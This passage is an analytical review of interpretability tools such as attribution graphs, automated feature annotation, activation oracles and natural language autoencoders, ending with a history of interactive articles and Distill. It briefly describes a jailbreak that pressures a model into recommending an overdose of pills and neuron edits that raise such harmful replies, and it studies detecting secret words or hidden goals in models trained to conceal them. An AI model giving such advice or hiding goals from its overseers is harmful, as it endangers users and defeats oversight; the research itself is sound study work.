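To test the diagram, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model by setting the features to a negative multiple of their usual activations. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but barely affected "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

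In their most persuasive test, the researchers swapped one group of features for another. They drew a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features where the first graph had Texas ones. When they inhibited the Texas group on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California group, the model output "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Swapping in features for places that are not US states sometimes required stronger activations, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

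### What the interventions can confirm

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results. But when researchers keep the attention weights fixed, changing one feature almost has to change the next one as the direct link predicts, because the prediction and the measured change both come from the same fixed weights. The effect of "Dallas" on "Texas" may therefore be weak evidence that the diagram is right. The change in the model's answer is better evidence because it depends on a longer chain of effects.

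The tests are also coarse. Setting a group of features to zero was often not enough to change the answer, so Ameisen and colleagues used negative values, which these features never take in normal use. In the acronym example, they also tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and chose the one with the largest effect on the output.

An attribution graph can predict the general effect of a change to the model but not the exact result. For example, the graph for 36 + 59 has one pathway for the answer's last digit and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph suggests, and the new last digit matches that of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2.

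Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader check on 20 prompts, switching off every feature in the graphs in turn and measuring how much each later feature changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the graph. This is good evidence for using influence to choose which nodes to keep. The check does not test whether the graph gets the direction of each effect right, because both measures ignore the sign.

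A link between neighbouring layers is more reliable than a chain that runs through the whole network. The team made the same change in the stand-in and in the original model, and compared the effects on later layers. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each further layer.

### When the graph misses the important step

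Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this is hard to quantify, and the estimate is based on their own judgment rather than a test. Their published examples come from the successful quarter, and even those diagrams show only a small fraction of what the model does. Readers who study only the published diagrams will probably expect too much from other graphs.

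Attention causes some of the failures. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph shows that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, but not that the model attended to the earlier one because it followed "Aunt". The program treats the attention weights as fixed, so the graph can't explain them.

The same problem is more serious when the reader doesn't already know the mechanism. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model chose answer B, 1945. The graph attributes this answer to a feature that was active on the text after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues had to investigate further to find three features that seem to mark correct answers.

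Errors in the transcoder can also hide the explanation. One prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source. Readers can at least see from error nodes that something is missing, but the graph leaves out inactive features without any sign of them. Claude has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To understand why it invents facts about someone, a researcher may need to know why those features stayed off. The team found these features only by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

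Features can also be too narrow. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A box named "say during" might therefore contain different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to check whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

### Public tools and replications

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for making attribution graphs and a version of the browser on Neuronpedia. The library, circuit-tracer, handles every step after the transcoders are trained. Hanna and colleagues tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page for version 0.5.0 lists transcoders for models with up to 27 billion. By default, a graph covers the most likely next tokens that together account for 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens.

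Neuronpedia requires no programming. A user types a prompt, waits for the graph, then pins, groups and labels nodes in the browser. Since August 2025, users have also been able to change the strength of a node or supernode and see the new output. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) demonstrates this with the Dallas prompt. Suppressing the "capital" supernode made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing "Texas" made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature produced "Sacramento". He considers this strong evidence for the circuit but not proof.

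The same month, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind published a joint review, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that several groups had reimplemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings on smaller models. Gemma 2 2B, for example, also activated Texas features before features for saying "Austin", and had shortcuts between Dallas and Austin. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by then, which shows that people were interested but not that they understood the graphs.

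The most informative replication may be Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, because it used a task that researchers had already analysed by other means. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 has to continue with a number above 11. The graph contained sensible features, including one that responds only to years ending in a number close to 11, suppresses lower numbers and promotes higher ones. It also contained a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The graph differed from the earlier analysis, mainly because many features responded only to narrow ranges of years. The review attributes this to how sparse transcoders are trained, so part of what a reader sees in such a graph may come from the transcoders rather than the model.

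The review gives a similar example for addition. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show separate features for particular combinations of numbers. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not its geometry, so they can break a smooth structure into pieces. A single graph shows only how the model computed one sum, such as 57 + 39. To learn how it adds in general, researchers have to compare graphs for many prompts.

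### Adding attention to the graph

Several newer projects try to add the missing attention step. The calculation is simple in principle, since a program can divide a head's query-key score among pairs of features, one from each position. But 200 active features at each position would give 40,000 pairs for just one head and one pair of positions.

The OpenMOSS group has trained sparse replacements for the attention layers as well as the MLPs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes how Neuronpedia displays the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Triangles stand for attention features and circles for transcoder features. When the reader selects a triangle, the panel of connections also lists the features and pairs of features that contributed most to the model attending from one position to the other. On the "Aunt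 Sally" prompt, this list could in principle show that the two occurrences of "Aunt" were responsible for that attention.

These graphs have more kinds of nodes and a second type of dashboard, so they may be harder to read even though they explain more. Another approach is to simplify the attention itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further to make its attention sparse and then draws the graph with circuit-tracer.

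Other projects use the same display to explain other things. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the features behind a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a concept. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that take both images and text. Human experts also work out the final circuit from the computed graph in that work.

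### When the links become unreadable

Attribution graphs are node-link diagrams, in which lines connect dots or boxes. The main alternative is a matrix, a grid with a row and a column for every node and a mark in each cell where two nodes are connected. *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, 2004) tested both on graphs with 20, 50 and 100 nodes. Once graphs had more than 20 nodes, people did better with matrices on most tasks, such as finding the node with the most links, but node-link diagrams remained better for finding a path between two nodes.

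People want to follow paths in an attribution graph, so a node-link diagram makes sense. The Dallas diagram has far fewer than 20 boxes, and a matrix would make its two routes harder to see. A pruned graph with hundreds of nodes is larger than anything in that experiment and often has tens of thousands of links, so probably no one can follow individual lines in it.

The browser partly avoids the problem because its list of inputs and outputs, sorted by strength, works like one row and one column of a matrix. Readers can use the full picture to find a node and the list to see what it connects to, then build a small node-link diagram from the nodes they have pinned. Each display suits its own task, but the reader never sees the connections of more than one unpinned node at a time. A reader who overlooks an important node early may never come across it again.

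Longer prompts make this worse. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features are active on each token. A 20-token prompt therefore has about 4,700 feature nodes before pruning, and a 1,000-token prompt has about 235,000. If pruning again removes nine in ten, more than 23,000 remain for the longer prompt. In August 2025, Neuronpedia limited prompts for the model Qwen3-4B to 64 tokens and introduced sideways scrolling for prompts longer than 16. Scrolling separates crowded nodes but pushes one end of a long link off the screen.

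The experiment with node-link diagrams and matrices measured how well people read abstract graphs, not whether they drew correct conclusions about a neural network. The evaluations in *Circuit Tracing* don't measure this either, because they test features, graphs and interventions rather than readers. Lindsey and colleagues say the browser is fairly complex and takes time to learn, and they designed their paper so that readers don't need it.

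The joint review lists how to measure understanding as an open question. It suggests comparing tools by how long researchers take to get from noticing a new behaviour to confirming the correct explanation. The comparison should include a group without any view of the model's internals, since the review points out that well-chosen prompts alone can suggest how a model works. In the Dallas example, a researcher in that group could replace "Dallas" with "Oakland" and see the answer change to "Sacramento", but could not tell from this whether the model had represented California as an intermediate step.

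## Larger models: filtering, grouping and machine-written summaries

Spending one minute on each of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units would take one person about 167 hours, or a little over four working weeks. Language models take far longer. The public dictionary that Birardi and Paulo (2026) used in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* has about 2.5 million features for the small model Gemma 2 2B. At one minute each and 1,920 working hours a year, one person would need almost 22 years to look at them all. The 50 million features and other directions on Neuronpedia would take more than 430 years.

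An attribution graph narrows the task to the features active on one prompt, but the reader still has to work out how they fit together. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours. Birardi and Paulo give about two hours for an experienced reader. Both papers take their figures from Lindsey and his collaborators, who helped develop the method, so a newcomer would probably be slower. At one to two hours each, 1,000 graphs would take one person six months to a year.

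Researchers can shorten the work by ranking features and reading only the top of the list, by merging related features into groups, or by having a language model read everything first and write a summary. Most recent systems do all three.

Ranking features by their influence on the output is the filtering method that takes the least work. A Gemma 2 2B graph for a short factual prompt typically has 600 to 5,000 features. In Patel and colleagues' graphs, a pruning threshold of 0.7 left about 585 features, and 0.4 left 40 to 80. But an influential feature doesn't always help people understand the output. Patel and colleagues had to instruct their language model to set aside features for punctuation and grammar.

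### Grouping features by description

The simplest way to form supernodes automatically is to group features with similar descriptions. Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, a commercial language model, for every step. It described each feature based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorted the 50 most influential features into named groups, using their descriptions, the prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens. It assigned the remaining features in batches of 50, then merged groups with the same meaning and dropped irrelevant ones. Processing a heavily pruned graph cost about 5 cents, and a dense one about 60 cents.

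The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model wrote a description of each group, and a language model then used that description in two tests. In the first, it had to pick the group's feature from ten feature descriptions. In the second, it had to pick which five of ten texts activated features in the group.

| Groups | Picking the feature | Picking the texts |
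|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 67% | 82% |
| Made by the pipeline from the top 100 features | 83% | 82% |
| Made at random | 22% | 55% |
| Made by the pipeline for addition problems | 87% | 70% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The pipeline's higher score on the feature test is weak evidence that its groups are better than people's, because it forms groups by matching descriptions and the test measures whether descriptions within a group match. People can also group features by their position and connections in the graph, which the test doesn't measure. On the text test, which is closer to what the features respond to, the pipeline's groups and people's groups scored the same.

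Patel and colleagues then wrote 100 two-step prompts like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with another country. The pipeline produced a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the pruned graph contained a suitable feature that the pipeline failed to group, and in the third, the pruned graph had no suitable feature.

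However, GPT-5 mini was given the prompt and the likely answers, and its training surely covered the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Its instructions were to name groups from the feature descriptions alone, but the prompt may still have biased it towards the expected intermediate step. A run with the prompt hidden would show how much this helped. Patel and colleagues did find that the groups affected Gemma's answers. Suppressing an intermediate group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its strength made that answer more likely. GPT-5 mini therefore didn't simply make up the groups, though it might still miss an unexpected step.

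Addition was a harder test because few people would guess the pattern that the useful features follow. As the graph for 36 + 59 showed, models can compute the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate pathways. On about 200 addition prompts, the pipeline produced groups with names such as "plus signs", "digit tokens" and "year digits". A language model judged that only 12 of the 1,885 names described any step of arithmetic.

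Yet the addition groups scored well on the automatic tests. A group of features that all respond to plus signs passes because it is easy to describe and recognise, but it does not show how the model adds. Patel and colleagues conclude that these scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything. Anyone who uses such scores to choose between annotation methods could therefore pick one that scores higher only because it produces more groups like "plus signs".

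### Grouping features by what they do

Another weakness of descriptions based on example texts is that the marked token may be far from both the cause of the activation and its effect. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this for individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

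Their system, also called ADAG, therefore groups neurons by attribution profile, which has two parts. For a neuron with activation a, the first part estimates how much each input token contributed to a:

xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the vector for token i. The second part estimates how much the neuron contributed to the score of each possible next token, using the same kind of formula that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applies to channels and class scores.

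Call the cosine similarity of two neurons' input profiles p and that of their output profiles q, with negative values set to zero. On one prompt, the neurons' overall similarity is

S = 2pq / (p + q)

S is high only if both p and q are high. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas" but differ in most of what they promote, so that p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. The ordinary average of p and q would be 0.5, but S is only 0.18. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, q is zero and so is S. The program averages S over all the prompts on which both neurons appear, then divides the neurons into as many clusters as the researcher chooses.

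With 64 clusters, almost no pairs of neurons within a cluster had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with about 10% of pairs under a standard clustering method. The clusters were not very distinct, though. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when clusters are tight and well separated, was 0.19.

A language model next describes what each cluster responds to and what it promotes. A simulator then scores the descriptions by correlation, as it does with labels for single features. For eight groups that people had chosen in the Dallas example, an expert's descriptions of the inputs scored 0.78 on average and the language model's scored 0.77. For the outputs, the expert's descriptions averaged 0.65 and the language model's 0.81. But each of the language model's descriptions was the best-scoring of 20 attempts, and the comparison involved only one expert.

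ADAG also produced a result on a question whose answer wasn't known in advance. In a known jailbreak, a user calls the assistant's earlier advice "ridiculous", claims to be in a rush and asks about leftover pills, and the model sometimes recommends taking them all. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of 50 replies. Silencing a cluster of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, though about a fifth of the replies became incoherent. Doubling the activity of a cluster of 23 neurons that responds to the word "ridiculous", which few people would have picked out from the prompt alone, raised it to 90%.

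One of the other labels, "urgent medication reminders", was misleading. Silencing that cluster stopped the harmful replies completely, and Arora and colleagues think it supports following instructions in general. They noticed this because they also looked at where the neurons were active.

Probe prompting names and groups features by how they behave on related prompts. For the Dallas prompt, a language model writes four or five variations, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The program runs them and records where each feature peaks. One feature peaked on "is" in the original prompt, as if it detected that word. In the variations it also peaked on "the" and "as", but always shortly before "capital", so the program named it "Say (capital)". Fixed rules sort the features into four roles, and features with the same role and name form a supernode. A researcher can trace each assignment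 back to the rule that produced it, which isn't possible when a language model does the grouping. Birardi and Paulo set the cut-offs in the rules by trial and error on a few graphs and did not measure how much the groups depend on them.

On the Dallas graph, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, whereas people had put 21 features into five. To compare the two sets, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for another state and its capital and activated the Dallas groups in their place. The model's answer changed to Austin for 40 of 49 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the human ones. The suppressed groups were automatic in both cases, so the human groups were tested only by activating them. Randomly chosen features never produced Austin. The most influential features did so for only six states, even when the researchers changed about 100 at once, so ranking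 features by influence doesn't identify the ones that carry a particular concept.

The success rate varied widely by subject. Across all pairs, swaps worked for 73% of state capitals, 78% of fictional characters and their authors, 42% of products and company founders, and 19% of paintings and painters. With random features, the rate was at most 8%. A swap counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups and strengths worked, so a researcher who tries only one combination should expect a lower rate. The random features had a similar search over strengths, which makes the comparison reasonable.

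In three of the four subjects, the random features lowered the original answer's score more than the labelled groups did. Almost any large disturbance can spoil an answer, but only the right one changes it to a specific alternative. An experiment that only switches a group off is therefore weak evidence that its label is correct.

### Letting a model choose what to read

When annotation is cheap, researchers can build many graphs and use a language model to choose which ones to examine. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. At 5 cents each, this would cost about $50, while doing it by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. GPT-5.4 then rated the graphs from 1 to 10 on five qualities, such as a hidden intermediate concept or an unexpected mechanism. The researchers used the ratings to narrow the set to ten graphs for human review and found two of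 them interesting.

In one prompt, Gemma completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Groups related to rivers were active although the text never mentions water, and Gemma went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that it was planning ahead, which is possible, but "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so the river features might simply have been active because Gemma was about to write "Fork". The other prompt was about a film that won a "Best ..." Academy Award, and the graph had separate groups for several award categories.

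Two out of ten is a good result for so little reading. Nobody reviewed a sample of the 990 rejected graphs, so what the filter missed is unknown. Even if the researchers had read 100 of them at random and found none of interest, as many as 3% of the rejected graphs, or about 30, could have been interesting. The rating instructions also list qualities seen in earlier graphs, so a graph showing an unfamiliar mechanism could easily have received a low rating.

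### Asking a model what an activation contains

Some researchers skip the graph and train a language model to answer questions about activations directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of the model under study for this purpose. The user types a question with a few placeholder tokens in it, and the program adds an activation v to the oracle's own state h at each placeholder:

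h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the same length as h. If h has length 10 and v has length 2, the program multiplies v by 5 before adding it, so activations from any layer are added at a suitable strength.

The oracle learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and the rest were tasks of predicting the words just before or after a piece of text. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. On another kind of secret, it scored 59% against 52%.

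This is a clear improvement, and asking a plain question is much easier than reading a graph. But on the secret words the oracle was wrong about four times in five, and its wrong answers read just like its right ones. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the answers carry no sign of certainty, and reports that asking the oracle to write down its confidence helps little. Omissions are hard to spot too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and points out that an activation can contain a concept that the oracle doesn't mention. An oracle's "no" is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't hiding something.

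Oracles also need training questions with known answers, and nobody knows the full contents of an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (May 2026), presents a method that avoids this requirement. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of text. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the text and estimates the activation as ĥ. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖². The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with text in place of the list of features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) motivates the method by noting that the results of tools such as attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves".

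The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the text describing its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions of the text back into activations and added the difference to Claude's activations. About half the time, the new line ended with "mouse" or "house".

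The texts also helped the researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the verbalizer's text suggested that Claude had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Because they could confirm the fault by inspecting the data, their conclusion did not depend on the text being accurate.

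The text is often inaccurate. For a passage about a historical dynasty, it might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They advise reading the text for its themes.

### Why a good reconstruction doesn't prove the text true

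A reconstruction score provides an automatic check on every text, which the other summaries lack, but Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that it checks only whether the text contains enough information to identify the activation. If the verbalizer wrote "a harbour at night" for every passage about tax law, and the reconstructor learned this pairing, the reconstruction could be excellent even though the text was completely wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training objective requires the text to relate to the activation's content. They start both models from ordinary summaries and penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that starting point, which makes such arbitrary pairings less likely but doesn't rule out false details.

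Some measurements support the objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose texts were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but simple linear classifiers were better than that system at sorting the same activations into categories. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that false claims and badly written passages became more common as training for reconstruction went on. They reduced the problem by scoring each text on the whole range of activations it could describe, not on a single best guess. Even with a perfect average score, a reader given a paragraph of several claims would not know which to believe. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) addresses this by judging each claim separately.

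The best reason to put up with verbalizers' errors is that their texts can contain information that reading the prompt would not provide. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether verbalizers merely work out what the input text was and summarise it, using models altered to conceal a secret word. The prompts did not contain the word, yet the verbalizers' texts included it at 14% to 27% of token positions, even though the verbalizers had been trained on the original models and not on the altered copies. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, likewise found that a verbalizer usually still works after light fine-tuning of its model.

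### ELIA's written explanations for heatmaps and graphs

A display can also pair its picture with a written explanation. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that does this for non-specialists. The application analyses OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on three pages. One page has a heatmap of how much each input token influenced each output token, another has charts comparing the prompt's activation with those of known kinds of task, and the third has a graph of features. On each page, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger model that can read images, writes an explanation from the picture and a list of key values.

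ELIA then checks the explanation. Qwen splits its own text into separate claims. A program compares the claims about numbers with the underlying data, and Qwen checks whether the claims about meaning are plausible given the data. In the published tests, 628 of 667 claims (94%) passed. The pass rate was lowest for one of the heatmap methods, at 87%.

Some of those passes mean very little. For example, ELIA verified the claim that early layers "dissect and encode the fundamental elements of the input text" because this is a well-established general principle. The claim would have passed for almost any prompt and any graph. Eidt and Feldhus use fixed rules and direct comparisons to limit the risk of a model approving its own mistakes, but no rule makes general knowledge about language models evidence about this particular model.

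The check also compares the text only with the graph, not with the model itself. The graph comes from a small transcoder with 512 features per layer, while the Gemma dictionary that Birardi and Paulo used has almost 200 times as many per layer. If the transcoder represents OLMo poorly, an explanation can match the graph perfectly and still be wrong about the model. Eidt and Feldhus did find that removing the features and paths in their graphs changed the output much more than removing random ones, so the graphs pick out parts that matter. That result doesn't show whether the labels describe those parts correctly.

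Eighteen computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience of language models, used all three pages in sessions of about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each page. Novices averaged 0.95 out of 1, intermediate users 0.98 and experts 1.00. Eidt and Feldhus interpret the small differences as a sign that the written explanations helped novices catch up.

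The scores can't support that. With nine questions, a score of 0.95 means the average novice got fewer than half a question wrong, so experts had almost no room to do better. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant, but with 18 people the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, which includes both no relationship and a strong one. More importantly, everyone had the written explanations. Students might have scored just as well without them, from the pictures alone or from the facilitator, whom they often asked for context.

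Their comments are more useful. Many felt overwhelmed by the main feature graph, even with an explanation beside it. They found the heatmap hardest to use and the three-dimensional map of tasks very clear, but that map, like other maps of activations, can be clear without being accurate.

### What the reader has to trust

A reader can closely examine only a few dozen features. A summary gives an overview of all of them, but the reader has to trust text that may be wrong. Summaries are usually the better choice for finding something to investigate, because a false lead wastes only the time needed to check it. The faulty Russian training data was found this way. Summaries are a poor choice for showing that something, such as a hidden goal, is absent, because neither a missing group nor an oracle's "no" is good evidence.

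Random checks are practical even for huge collections. Reading a random 400 of 2.5 million labels at one minute each takes less than seven hours and estimates the share of wrong labels to within about five percentage points. It doesn't identify which of the unread labels are wrong, so anyone relying on a particular label still has to test it. The test should use evidence that the summarising model didn't have, as Birardi and Paulo's swaps do when they change the studied model's answer to a specific city.

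None of these studies tested whether readers notice when a summary is wrong. An experiment could give one group ELIA's graph alone, a second group the graph with an accurate explanation, and a third group the graph with an explanation that makes one false claim about which feature drives the answer. All three groups would then predict what happens when the experimenter switches that feature off. If the third group did worse than the first, the false explanation would have stopped people from seeing what was in the graph.

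## Interactive articles as a medium for explaining machine learning

ELIA generates a new explanation for every prompt. An interactive article takes far longer to make, because a person writes the text and designs figures that readers can change. The form suits machine learning because many of its ideas concern what happens when a number changes. For example, a slider lets readers see a t-SNE map at many perplexity values, where a printed page might show only two.

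### Victor's explorable explanations

Interactive articles were earlier called "active essays". Red Blob Games, a website of interactive tutorials, quotes a definition by the computer scientist Alan Kay's team, who used the term for a text combined with pieces of program and the simulations they produce. The more common name, "explorable explanation", comes from the interface designer Bret Victor. His *Explorable Explanations* (2011) aimed to help people question an author's assumptions instead of accepting them.

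One of his examples analyses a proposal to charge Californian car owners $18 a year to fund state parks. Readers can drag the $18 to another amount, and the next paragraph immediately updates the budget, the likely condition of the parks and the change in visitor numbers. Another example describes a digital audio filter, with graphs that redraw as the reader adjusts two settings. By trying different settings, readers can discover that the formula in the text is only an approximation and see where it becomes inaccurate.

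Both examples also make sense to someone who never interacts with them. Victor considered this essential and criticised interactive widgets that leave people to work everything out for themselves.

The name caught on, but in a 2024 postscript Victor complains that people now use it for almost any article with interactive pictures. Most of these articles teach, whereas he meant a written argument whose facts and calculations readers can inspect and edit. He had already proposed two tests in Dynamicland's *journal / ramble / micro-rant* (2016), on the website of his research lab. The tests are whether a reader can learn something from the model that its author doesn't know, and whether a reader could use the model to argue against the author.

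### Explanation as research work

According to Cho and colleagues, interactive articles became more common in machine learning after Chris Olah, who later led the Circuits work, published a series of interactive blog posts in 2014. *Explorable Explanations* (Case, 2014) describes a workshop where about 20 people collected design patterns for teaching this way.

Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, argued that such explanations deserve credit as research. They use "research debt" for the effort that builds up when researchers publish ideas without digesting them or explaining them well. If everyone in a field has to understand N colleagues' ideas, each person's total effort is roughly

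a + bN

Here a is the effort of explaining one's own idea and b is the effort of understanding one other person's.

If people spend 10 hours explaining an idea and each of 50 colleagues needs 5 hours to understand it, the total is 10 + 5 × 50 = 260 hours. Spending 60 hours on the explanation would lower the total to 210 if it cut each colleague's reading time to 3 hours. With only 10 colleagues, the same change would raise the total from 60 hours to 90. The argument for spending more time on explanations is therefore strongest for ideas that many people need.

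Olah and Carter also argue that explaining an idea is more than polishing it, because a good explanation often changes the idea and can take as much understanding as the original discovery. Gabriel Goh's article about momentum, a method that speeds up training by carrying over part of each previous step, gives some support to this. Goh built an interactive diagram of how the method behaves. According to Distill (2018), building it exposed gaps in his thinking, including one about a surprising effect of momentum on the mathematical quantities that govern how fast training converges.

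Goh's article appeared in Distill, an online journal launched in 2017 to publish this kind of work. By August 2018, Distill had published 12 papers and reached more than a million readers. *Feature Visualization*, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the activation atlas article and the Circuits series appeared there, so researchers first learned much of what they know about displays of image networks from interactive articles.

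### One article and its devices

*The Beginner's Guide to Dimensionality Reduction* teaches the projection methods behind maps such as activation atlases. Two doctoral students wrote it for people with no intuition for these methods. Every figure uses the same artworks from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, so readers don't have to learn a new dataset for each method (Conlen, 2021, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*).

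The main device is scrolling, which rearranges the figure to match each new section of text. The artworks first line up by brightness, which reduces each one to a single number. They then spread out over a plane according to a simple two-dimensional rule. The last part introduces PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, three methods that data scientists use in practice.

In the two-dimensional part, readers can use a slider to change a weight in the simple rule and watch the artworks move. At the end, each of three buttons redraws the same artworks with one of the three methods and shows information about that method. Because the artworks are the same, readers can tell that differences between the maps don't come from the data.

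Readers can hover over an artwork to see information about it, and click another button to open a more technical explanation. Hiding these details keeps the page simple for beginners, but readers who don't click will miss the technical explanation.

Some articles also put controls inside sentences. In *Beat Basics*, which explains two musical rhythms, readers can play a rhythm by hovering over certain words or over the large circular diagrams beside the text.

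In *Communicating with Interactive Articles*, Hohman, Conlen and colleagues (2020) examined sixty articles and identified five strengths of the form: connecting people with data, making systems playful, prompting readers to reflect, personalising the text and reducing mental effort. They support these mainly with research on education, journalism and visualization. They cite a study by McKenna and colleagues in which people preferred articles that advance by scrolling or in steps to static ones, but engagement did not differ significantly between scrolling and steps. They also cite a study by Zhi and colleagues, which found that people understood more from slideshows than from scrolling pages.

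Hohman told Storybench that the techniques give "a moderate boost in information retention". They may, but the review did not test this on articles about machine learning, and it notes that there is little direct evidence that interactive articles help people learn.

### What the articles cost and why Distill paused

Someone has to design and program each of these devices. Conlen created Idyll, a markup language, to reduce this work. The scrolling version of one article about a statistical method still needed 736 lines for layout and behaviour in addition to 109 lines of text, not counting the code that draws the graphics. His later language, Fidyll, reduced the 736 lines to 320 and also produces a PDF, slides and a video from the same file.

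*Living Papers*, a similar toolkit, generates both a web page and a static PDF. A static copy is useful because browsers change and interactive code can fail. Conlen suspects that a problem with Chrome's audio system stopped some readers from using the virtual guitar in *How To: Tune a Guitar*. Authors also have to adapt figures for phones, which have less space and no mouse to hover with.

Software reduces the code needed to make an interactive article, but it doesn't replace design skill. Distill's editors tried to provide that skill themselves. In 2018, they reported that helping authors could take 20 to 80 hours per article, all unpaid and on top of their normal jobs.

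On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year break that they might extend indefinitely. They had founded the journal because they believed formal publication would earn authors academic credit and so lead to more articles of this kind, but in *Distill Hiatus* (2021) they write that "we no longer believe this theory of impact". In their view, more open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones remained unmoved. They thought the main obstacle for authors was "the amount of effort it takes to produce these articles", together with the rare mix of scientific and design skills required, rather than a lack of venues.

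The journal format made things worse because editors spent weeks helping authors and then had to decide whether to reject their articles. Critics also objected to how many articles came from the editors, who were among the few people able to write them. Several volunteers burned out. The editors concluded that most such work would do better as self-published web pages.

Distill's difficulties don't refute the argument about research debt. A million readers across 12 papers is about 83,000 per paper. With that many readers, 80 hours of an editor's work on a paper would save as much time as it took if each reader saved about three and a half seconds. But a handful of volunteers put in those hours for the benefit of strangers. Nobody measured how much time readers saved, and many of them probably only glanced at the page.

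### What came after Distill

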